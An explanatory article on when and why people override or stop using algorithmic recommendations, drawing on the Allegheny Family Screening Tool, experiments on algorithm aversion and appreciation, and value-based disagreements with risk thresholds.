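# Human override of algorithmic decisions and disengagement from automated recommendations

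## What counts as overriding or disengaging from a system?

Software now supplies predictions, recommendations and warnings to people who decide about bail, medical tests, shop stock and reports of child abuse. In many of these jobs, a person makes the final decision and can follow the output, change it, reject it or stop consulting the system. An *override* is a decision that rejects or reverses a system's output in a particular case. *Disengagement* means switching a system off, or no longer consulting it, for a period, a task or a class of cases.

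A child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows how an override comes about. Call screeners there take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide with their supervisors whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate the family. Since August 2016, a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has given them a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) describes the score in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The first version predicted narrower outcomes. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) explains that one model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the report was screened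 out, and another predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it was screened in. Staff saw the higher of the two scores.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which the supervisor makes the final decision and may disagree with the screener, the score or both. The model's inputs included criminal history. In a summary of the study under the same title, the research group GroupLens (2022) quotes a worker who objected that a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Suppose such a record helps push a family's score to 17, and the screener recommends no investigation. The county has overridden the score if the supervisor agrees with the screener, but has followed it if the supervisor sides with the score, even though the screener disagreed.

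The definition does not refer to a state of mind. According to Cheng and colleagues, caseworkers assessed the referral and settled on a recommendation before they ran the tool. A worker who had already decided on "screen out" and kept to it after seeing the 17 has still overridden the score, and a decision that matches the score may not have been influenced by it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that, in research on AI advice generally, a rate of agreement does not show how the advice influenced anyone. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An override is also a behaviour, and a poor measure of what the person thinks of the machine.

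### Predictions, recommendations, warnings and automatic actions

A *prediction* is an estimate of some fact, such as the chance that a child will enter foster care. A person can believe it, discount it or weigh it against other things, but cannot override it, because it does not specify an action. A *recommendation* specifies an action, which the person can accept, adjust or refuse.

The step from a score to a recommendation is often informal. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who reads a high risk score as a recommendation to test the patient. Cheng and colleagues made the step explicit for the AFST by treating scores of 15 to 20 as a recommendation to investigate, 1 to 9 as a recommendation not to, and 10 to 14 as no recommendation. Under that rule, a worker who screens out a family overrides the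 tool if the score is 15 but not if it is 14. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that social workers disagreed with the AFST's scores about one-third of the time. Any such figure depends on the cut-offs used to turn scores into recommendations.

An *automatic action* takes effect unless someone intervenes. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human used to perform. A person can interrupt the action, reverse it or switch the device off, and doing nothing counts as following the system.

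A default falls between a recommendation and an automatic action. When the AFST's foster-care score reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to investigate. Despite the label, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the flag only sets the default and does not oblige staff to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff investigated 66% of the cases with this label, so they overrode the default in about a third.

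A *warning* draws attention to a condition, such as a possible interaction between two drugs, and may leave the person to decide whether to look into it, change course, or dismiss the warning and carry on. In medicine, overriding an alert usually means dismissing it, whether the doctor read it and judged the risk acceptable or clicked it away unread.

### Degrees of departure

Rejection is the extreme case. In a *modification*, or partial override, the person adjusts the output and keeps part of it. In stock allocation, for example, someone who receives a recommendation to send 60 handbags to a shop can send 45. Screening can also have more than two outcomes, because the county lets its staff respond to a report with services or referrals instead of a formal investigation. Offering help to a high-scoring family without opening an investigation is arguably a modification, though it would appear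 as a rejection in a dataset that records only whether the case was screened in.

Disengagement differs from both because it covers outputs the person has not yet seen. A screener who stops looking at the scores on truancy calls has not rejected any particular score. Lee and See warn that even this is a simplification, because automation can have many modes and people often rely on it by degrees. A pilot might hand over one function and keep another.

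*Withdrawal* is an organisation's decision to stop using a system altogether. The child welfare systems of Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped privately built prediction tools after brief trials, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the tools' high error rates and opacity. Los Angeles was later implementing a new model from the team that developed the AFST, so the county had not given up on predicting risk.

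Some decisions fit none of these categories. In the period De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, 7.5% of referrals had no score displayed, so the worker had nothing to override. Regulation also required an investigation of certain calls, including those about bodily injury or sexual abuse, which left the worker no discretion.

### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

If a system's output is either right or wrong, and the person either follows it or overrides it, there are four possible results.

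| | The person follows | The person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | A correct decision | Under-reliance: rejecting correct advice |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance: accepting incorrect advice | A correction of the system |

Raees and Papangelis call following incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. They call reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this definition, a person who always follows an excellent system will make few mistakes but is not relying on it appropriately, because they never distinguish its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

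Many cases of over-reliance come from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated output without checking it enough, including when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking". Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a screener passes over a child in danger because the score is low. In a *commission error*, the person acts on a wrong output, as when a screener sends an investigator to a safe home because the score is high.

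The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers had simulated the product and made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the figures measure how readers respond to supposed AI advice and are not an error rate for a working clinic.

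*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Some definitions omit the condition about accuracy. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* counts any conscious or unconscious reluctance to accept algorithmic recommendations. It illustrates the term with an experiment at Tapestry, a New York fashion group, where stock allocators sometimes overruled a model whose workings they could inspect and more readily accepted one they could not. Under this broader definition, an allocator who corrects for a real flaw in the model is showing aversion. The narrower definition avoids this problem but requires evidence about whether the algorithm or the alternative was more accurate.

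Both terms refer to causes rather than the results shown in the table's cells. For example, a radiologist who carefully checks a wrong suggestion but still agrees with it because the image is misleading shows over-reliance without automation bias.

The older terms *misuse* and *disuse* describe how people treat a machine as a whole. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) counts voluntarily activating or disengaging automation as ordinary *use*, so switching a system off is not in itself a fault. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated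 controllers and lost the benefit of them. Disuse can occur without any override, since an operator who never turns the controller on receives no output to reject.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which they attribute to designers ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, if one reading in 1,000 indicates a real fault, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds on 5% of healthy readings will sound about 51 times in 1,000 readings. About 50 of those alarms will be false. If an operator learns to ignore the alarm, the cause is its design. Parasuraman and Riley use a fourth term, *abuse*, for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance, and they hold that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

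The table assumes that someone can tell whether the output was right. This is hard with a probability, because a family with a 30% chance of some event will usually not experience it, even if the estimate is accurate. Even across many cases, the answer can change. Cheng and colleagues first found that the AFST alone was more accurate than workers who had the tool. Their *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) reversed the result, and they concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. The numerical measures based on the four results have the same problem.

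### Five grounds for an override

People override for different reasons, and the reason determines what would show them to be mistaken.

The clearest reason to override a system is a *detected error*, where the person sees that the output is wrong by the system's own standard, perhaps because an input is false or a sensor has failed. In Allegheny County, faulty database queries caused many errors by feeding zeros into the AFST in place of real values, so some families received wrong scores. Staff investigated only 57% of the cases wrongly labeled "mandatory", against 66% of all cases with that label. Yet the workers had probably not spotted the fault, because the tool displayed none of its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers could still consult the correct records and the call itself, which apparently let them correct errors without recognizing them as errors.

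They were using something closer to *private information*, relevant facts that the person has and the system does not. McLaughlin and Spiess include it in a formal model of a judge deciding bail. The judge learns something from the defendant's answers in court, the algorithm uses patterns in a large database of past defendants, and neither has the other's evidence. Kawakami and colleagues found that hotline workers' knowledge of a family's context beyond the model's data was one of the main influences on how much they relied on the score.

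In a *conflict of values*, a person may accept the prediction but reject the goal or trade-off used to turn it into a recommendation. Allegheny County DHS (2024) lists among the AFST's aims both fewer missed signs of future maltreatment and fewer intrusive investigations of low-risk families. Any cut-off strikes a balance between these aims, and a supervisor can believe the score but disagree with the balance. Workers may also disagree with the goal. Cheng and colleagues concluded that workers were pursuing "fundamentally different outcomes" from the ones the tool predicts.

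An override can also serve *the trust of those affected*. A screener might think a high score is accurate but still not send an investigator, because the family came forward to ask for help and a visit would make their neighbours afraid to do the same. A stakeholder-trust override like this one concerns the public's confidence in the agency or the decision. The screener may still fully trust the software, which is the kind of trust Lee and See discuss.

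The last ground is *self-protection*, which can either suppress an override or prompt one. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, it suppresses overrides because the judge faces an extra personal penalty, such as an audit or a public backlash, for an error made against the algorithm's recommendation. Let *a* be the loss from jailing someone harmless, *b* the loss from releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear, and *d* the extra penalty for having released that person against advice. Without the penalty, the judge releases anyone whose risk is at or below *a*/(*a* + *b*). When the algorithm recommends jail, the penalty lowers that threshold to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *d*). If *a* is 1, *b* is 3 and *d* is 1, the threshold drops from 25% to 20%, and the judge keeps a defendant with an estimated risk of 22% in jail to protect the judge's own reputation. Self-protection can prompt an override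 when people are blamed for a kind of mistake whatever the software recommended. A screener who expects a scandal over a missed case, but no complaint over a needless visit, has a motive to investigate low-scoring families too.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated around 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores, which they attribute to the workers' use of other information. The data partly support this explanation, since workers investigated a far higher share of the cases whose scores the fault had lowered than of other cases with similar displayed scores. Defensive caution could still account for some of the remaining investigations, because a record of decisions does not show which of the two reasons led to each one.

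People who override a system because they detect an error or have private information think that the output is mistaken, or that it would change if the system had the missing evidence. Those who override because of their values, to keep the trust of those affected or to protect themselves need not dispute any fact. One way to distinguish the two groups is to ask whether the person would still depart from the output if certain that the prediction was correct. The worker who dismissed the ten-year-old prison term could answer either way. The objection is factual if the worker meant that old sentences do not predict present danger, and data on other families could refute it. Such data would not settle the matter if the worker meant that a parent who has served a sentence should not go on being penalized for it.

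## What makes people follow or reject a system's output?

Whether people follow a system's output often depends on the mistakes they have seen it make, their confidence in their own judgment and the effort of checking. Some people also reject the output on moral grounds or for fear of blame. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that pay participants small bonuses for accurate forecasts, so those who ignore the better forecaster earn less.

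### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) traced much of the reluctance to use algorithms to seeing one fail. In their first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played MBA admissions officers. They used eight facts from each application, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how real former students had ranked against their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

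Before the paid rounds, the researchers divided participants into four groups. Some saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, some did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count in all ten paid rounds. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1. *An example data analysis*, which reworks the original data, reports how many people in each group chose the model.

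| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59 of 91 | 65% |
| Their own results | 57 of 90 | 63% |
| The model's results | 23 of 90 | 26% |
| Both | 21 of 90 | 23% |

Participants in all four groups would have done better to use the model. Its forecasts in the paid rounds were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own forecasts, and using it would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38.

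A miss of 22 percentiles is still large, and someone who had watched only the model could reasonably conclude that it was worse than they had expected. It is harder to defend the choice of people who saw both forecasters, because across the five experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues ran, 83% of them had seen the model do better in the practice rounds. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

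The effect also appeared when the model had a bigger advantage. In two online experiments, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and the model's average error was about half theirs. People who had seen the model's forecasts were again less likely to bet on it. They were also less likely to do so in a version of the admissions task where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts instead of the participant's own.

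People seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model in the first experiment was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among participants who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

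Earlier writers had suggested that people hold out for a perfect forecast and believe that only a human can make one. The larger airline experiment counts against this, because participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. Among those who thought this, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. This drop was much smaller than in the first experiment, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task and the people.

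The admissions experiments also measured a form of disengagement rather than overrides, because participants committed themselves for ten rounds before seeing any of the model's forecasts for those rounds. Their choice does not show how they would have treated each forecast on its merits.

### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Nearly two-thirds of the control group chose the model, so these results are not evidence that people distrust algorithms from the outset. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as evidence of a general aversion to algorithms. Their own experiments found that people often prefer algorithmic advice.

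In one of them, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged 415 earlier guesses. The correct answer was 164 pounds. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved:

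weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

When people estimated a weight in pounds, they relied more on advice labeled as an algorithm's than on the same advice labeled as other people's. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was labeled as an algorithm's, and 30% when it was labeled as other people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would therefore settle on 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the other. The same preference appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. When the researchers asked other academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the academics expected people to rely more on the advice labeled as other people's.

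However, the preference was only relative. When the adviser is one randomly chosen person, averaging the two opinions is generally the most accurate policy, which means giving the advice a weight of 50%. Advice that pools 415 guesses should get more weight than that, but participants gave it less than half even when they thought it came from an algorithm.

### How both findings can be true

Participants in Logg and colleagues' weight experiment saw no record of the algorithm's past mistakes, much like the control group in the admissions experiment. Both groups tended to favour the algorithm.

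Whether people follow a model also depends on the alternative. People discount almost any advice in favour of their own opinion, so when they choose between themselves and a model, distrust of the model is hard to separate from attachment to their own view. To separate the two, Logg and colleagues varied whose estimate competed with the algorithm's, and participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the competing estimate was their own. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger than when it was themselves, though they warn about comparing separate experiments. Attachment to one's own view cannot explain everything, since seeing the model err also made people less willing to choose it over a stranger.

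The subject of the advice may matter too. In older studies that Logg and colleagues review, people relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's. Neither result is clearly algorithm aversion in the narrow sense, because a friend's knowledge of someone's taste may make their suggestions better than software's, and it is unclear how much weight one doctor's opinion deserves. The song forecasters may have been willing to rely on an algorithm because a song's chart position, unlike taste in music, has a right answer.

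Some evidence fits neither account well, and suggests that people do not always turn against an algorithm after seeing it fail. In work by Dijkstra that Logg and colleagues also describe, people considering logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an expert system than from a human, even after they had seen the system err.

### Confidence in one's own judgment

People are more likely to override a system when they lose confidence in it or gain confidence in themselves. The second admissions experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues isolated the effect of self-confidence by varying the payment rule. All 206 participants saw both their own results and the model's. Some then earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which was an easy target. Others earned money only for forecasts within 5 percentiles, and the rest received a bonus based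 on their average error.

People with the easy target chose the model less often. They had about as much confidence in the model as everyone else (2.84 against 2.73) but more confidence in themselves (3.20 against 2.67), and a statistical analysis linked their choices to their confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the model. This suggests that people are most inclined to rely on their own judgment when a task feels easy, whether or not the system is better at it.

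Most people who reported equal confidence in the model and the human forecaster bet on the human, particularly after they had seen the model perform.

Expertise can also make people less willing to follow an algorithm. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Experts may have private information that justifies an override, but in this experiment their own knowledge did not make up for the advice they discounted.

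### The right to adjust

People who reject a model because they know it will sometimes be wrong may accept it if they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* with 288 people who forecast how high-school students had ranked on a maths test. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could only use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

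The size of the permitted change hardly affected whether people accepted the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% accepted a model they could not change. Among those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. A shift of 2 percentiles does little to improve a forecast that misses by 17.5, so participants apparently wanted some say in the result more than the power to correct it. They also used less than the full adjustment allowed, and those limited to 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average.

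A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether this willingness lasts after people receive feedback. Participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned their average error and then chose a method for ten more. Among those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not adjust it. The errors in the second round were as follows.

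| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

Participants chose from the methods available to them, so the performance gaps may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each method. Still, small adjustments did no visible harm, and people who made them did much better than people who ignored the model.

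People may like being able to adjust forecasts whether they come from an algorithm or a person. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues let some people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles. This raised the share willing to use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share willing to use a model's from 46% to 69%. The researchers also acknowledge that tight limits on adjustment could reduce accuracy where forecasters have important information that the model lacks, though their participants worked from the same facts as the model.

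In performance reviews, managers care about which rating an algorithm recommends as well as whether it is accurate. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys with 242 experienced managers. Each manager evaluated a hypothetical employee and could use an algorithm that scored the employee's customer relationships. About 60% used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one. The managers' reluctance was associated with concern about damaging their relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was technically flawed.

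Here, managers who could adjust the final score were no more likely to use a low rating than managers who could not. They were more likely to use one when they could change how much weight the calculation gave to different parts of the customer feedback. With that option, 63% used the algorithm despite its low rating, about the same share as when the rating was high.

The researchers' explanation is that managers who dislike a rating want to know what went into it, and being allowed to change the number does not tell them. Changing the weights made managers feel they understood the algorithm's reasoning. UNSW BusinessThink reports that this perceived understanding led managers to use the algorithm more, while a general sense of autonomy and the time spent experimenting did not. Another possibility is that some managers liked the weights because they could use them to get a more favorable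 score, and then said they understood the result.

Participants in the forecasting experiments were paid to be accurate, so their only reason to avoid the model was that it might be wrong, and a little control was enough to reassure them. But a manager who dreads giving someone bad news gains little from being able to raise a low rating slightly. On this evidence, letting people adjust the output is more likely to increase use when they doubt a system's accuracy than when they dislike its conclusion.

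### Seeing how a model works

Stock allocators at the fashion group Tapestry more readily accepted recommendations from a model they could not inspect than from one they could. Brown describes the field experiment in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. The allocators decided which products to send to shops and how many. For half of these decisions, they received recommendations based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and other information, including promotions and holidays. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' initial judgments.

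The researchers call their main explanation *overconfident troubleshooting*. Suppose the simple average recommends sending 60 handbags to a shop because sales jumped last week. An allocator can see where the number came from, decide that one unusual customer caused the jump and cut the shipment to 30. The allocator may be right, but nothing in the calculation confirms it. Interviews showed that allocators often made up such accounts of how the inputs had led to the output, and overruled the simple model because of them. They could not explain the machine-learning model's output in this way. They also knew colleagues had helped develop and test that model, which reassured them.

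Brown reports that where the two models performed similarly, overruling the simple one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of interpretability, because the opaque model also had more data and the backing of colleagues. Allocators may have had good reason to doubt a formula that ignored holidays, but that would not explain the losses where the models performed equally well. Understanding the system may have had a different effect in the performance reviews because managers there could build their objections into the calculation and then use its result, whereas the allocators acted on theirs by overruling the result.

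People can also learn how reliable a model is without seeing how it works. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its prediction, and others also learned its overall accuracy, its confidence in that prediction or its accuracy for similar people. Any information about performance improved people's decisions. Figures specific to the case also helped them tell when to follow the model, even though the researchers chose cases so that half of the model's mistakes came with misleadingly high figures.

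### The effort of checking

Following a system often takes less work than overriding it, as it does with Allegheny County's "mandatory" cases. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a little extra work. They asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The instructions attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and planted the errors. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct value.

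The extra work of entering a value discouraged both justified and unjustified overrides. Participants who had to do it let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the advantage disappeared in an analysis that accounted for personal characteristics and time spent on the task. The wish to avoid effort can also encourage rejection when rejecting is quicker, as when a clinician with alert fatigue dismisses a warning unread.

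An output is easier to accept when people see it before they have formed a view. In the first maths-test experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecasts and could use them freely ended up 8 percentiles away from them on average, compared with 19 for people who made their forecasts without seeing the model's. This pull towards a first suggestion is called *anchoring*, and Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was stronger when people had little time to decide. The Allegheny caseworkers who settled on a recommendation before running the screening tool were partly protected from it.

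Beck and colleagues also varied the first three figures, so that some participants began with three errors and others with none. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people quickly turn against an algorithm that errs. Differences in set-up may explain this. Participants in the admissions experiment learned the true result after each practice forecast and then had to commit to one forecaster. The emissions checkers had to find the mistakes themselves, and they could compare each new figure with the table. A system's past errors may matter less when people can check its current output.

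A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy. Attitudes to AI had a clearer effect. Among participants surveyed a week earlier, those with a favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

Participants also corrected some types of error more often than others. They corrected 82% of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to notice, even though the rules were on the screen.

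## When is an override a disagreement about values?

Two people can accept the same prediction and still decide differently because they disagree about how bad each possible mistake would be. A judge can jail a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble, or release one who goes on to commit a crime. Judges who worry more about the second mistake will jail people at a lower level of risk.

### One prediction, two decisions

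Let *p* be the probability that harm will follow unless someone acts, *d* the cost of acting needlessly and *h* the cost of failing to act when harm would follow. Assume that acting always prevents the harm. A person who acts then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*d*, because the action is needless with probability 1 − *p*. A person who does nothing has an expected cost of *ph*. Acting costs less when

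*ph* > (1 − *p*)*d*

Adding *pd* to both sides gives *p*(*d* + *h*) > *d*, so the rule is to act when

*p* > *d*/(*d* + *h*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, since *d*/(*d* + *h*) equals 1/(1 + *h*/*d*). McLaughlin and Spiess's bail threshold has the same form before they add the penalty for going against advice.

Suppose a bail system treats releasing someone who then offends as four times as bad as jailing someone harmless (*h*/*d* = 4). It recommends jail when the risk is above 1/5, or 0.20. A judge who thinks the first mistake is only twice as bad would jail people above 1/3, or about 0.33. The judge's decisions match the recommendations below 0.20 and above 0.33, but for a defendant with a risk of 0.25, the system recommends jail and the judge orders release.

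If the judge releases 150 defendants whose risk falls between the two thresholds and averages 26%, about 39 will offend and 111 will not. The comparison of the two options below counts each needless jailing as one unit of harm.

| | Cost of jailing all 150 | Cost of releasing all 150 |
|---|---|---|
| **System's weights** (*h*/*d* = 4) | 111 | 156 |
| **Judge's weights** (*h*/*d* = 2) | 111 | 78 |

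The system and the judge weigh the possible harms differently, and each chooses the option that is less harmful by those weights. If a follow-up study found exactly 39 offenders, it would confirm the prediction but wouldn't resolve their disagreement over the weights.

A difference in cost ratios explains only some overrides. This judge would override only recommendations to jail, and only when the risk is between 0.20 and 0.33. If the judge releases someone with a risk of 0.60, there must be another reason, such as private information or a value that the ratio leaves out.

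Two people with the same values can also have different thresholds. If an investigation prevents only half of the harm it is meant to prevent, the threshold becomes *d*/(*d* + *h*/2). For someone who sets *h*/*d* at 4, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.33. A child-welfare supervisor who shares the county's priorities but doubts that investigations help much would therefore make the same decisions as one who thinks they help more but worries more about needless ones. Evidence about what investigations achieve could change the first supervisor's mind but not the second's.

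### Values that no cost ratio captures

The threshold rule judges an action only by its expected results, which makes it a form of *consequentialism*. Bartels (2008) contrasts this with *deontology*, which judges actions by rules and forbids some, such as knowingly harming an innocent person, even when they would lead to a better outcome.

Consent often works like such a rule. A surgeon who respects a competent patient's refusal will not operate, whether the risk of leaving the disease untreated is 30% or 99%. No cost ratio can produce this behavior, because the threshold *d*/(*d* + *h*) is always below 1 if failing to act has any cost, so a high enough risk will exceed it.

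A judge may believe that a defendant is likely to offend and still think it wrong to jail someone for a crime they have not committed, because desert depends on what people have done. Equal treatment depends on a comparison between people. If two accomplices face the same charge and have risks of 0.19 and 0.21, the bail system would release one and jail the other. A judge who objects to that cannot express the objection by giving either defendant's release or detention a fixed weight, because the objection depends on what happens to the other defendant.

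The rule could treat these values as further losses to estimate and add in, but only for people who are willing to trade them against other things. *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2022) cites research on *protected values*, which people refuse to compromise whatever the consequences. It is also hard to program moral rules in as limits on what an algorithm may do, because there are many of them, they conflict, and people rank them differently from one situation to the next.

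Dignity can depend on how an organisation reaches a decision as well as on the result. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* describes "robodebt", an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. Officials had previously used data matching to find discrepancies in people's reported income and investigated the 20,000 most extreme cases themselves. The automated version treated every discrepancy as an overpayment and sent a demand for repayment. Recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes for benefits paid up to seven years earlier. In 2020, the government said it would refund 470,000 wrongly issued debts, worth A$721 million.

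The article argues that the pursuit of efficiency crowded out compassion, respect and fairness, which officials could consider when they handled cases themselves. But robodebt also made factual errors, because it averaged income over the year and so made some people appear to have earned money while they were out of work. An official who cancelled one of those debts would have been correcting an error. The objection to making recipients prove their innocence is different, because it would apply even if every debt had been real.

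### Principled resistance or an excuse?

Hannon, Ciriello and Gal (2024) argue in *Just Because We Can, Doesn't Mean We Should* that research on algorithm aversion has paid too little attention to objections like these. They argue that earlier work mostly blames bias and irrationality when people refuse to use an algorithm, because it assumes that people judge technology by its usefulness, when they may be judging it by their values. They examine the moral assumptions in this literature using consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They conclude that some of what researchers call aversion may be "principled resistance", which can be constructive if it leads to systems that better serve society's needs and values.

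An override is most plausibly a disagreement about values when the person rejects the algorithm's goal. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) describes algorithms as generally better than people at forecasting or at making the best decisions in pursuit of "a specified goal". A judge can accept this and still refuse a recommendation because she rejects the goal. This explanation is less plausible for the admissions experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, where participants earned money for accurate forecasts and had no obvious moral reason to prefer their own.

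Some refusals may be principled, but people can also cite values to excuse habit or prejudice. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) discusses employment offices where an algorithm recommends which job seekers should receive training and a caseworker makes the final decision. The caseworker may notice something relevant that the data omit. But a prejudiced caseworker could deny training to people from a group with low employment, which would help keep that group's employment low. Either caseworker could say that they were treating the job seeker as an individual.

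People sometimes override algorithms for reasons that have little to do with morality. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a formal model in which less skilled workers could override an algorithm to look more skilled, even though this leads to worse decisions. Practical constraints also matter. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a study of front-line workers in housing services, found that caseworkers shifted their overrides toward a type of service when places in it opened up. This may be a sensible use of scarce places, but a caseworker who explained those overrides only by the client's dignity would be leaving out part of the reason.

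### Experiments on moral objections

People object to machines making moral decisions, even when they know the machine's decision turned out well. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports a series of online experiments in which participants read about a decision made by either a human or a computer, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make it. Each experiment in the table recruited about 240 people from the United States and Canada.

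| Decision | Human | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In another experiment, 485 people read about a military strike on a terrorist that either succeeded or killed four children instead. They preferred a human decision-maker in both cases, and the outcome did not reliably change how strong that preference was.

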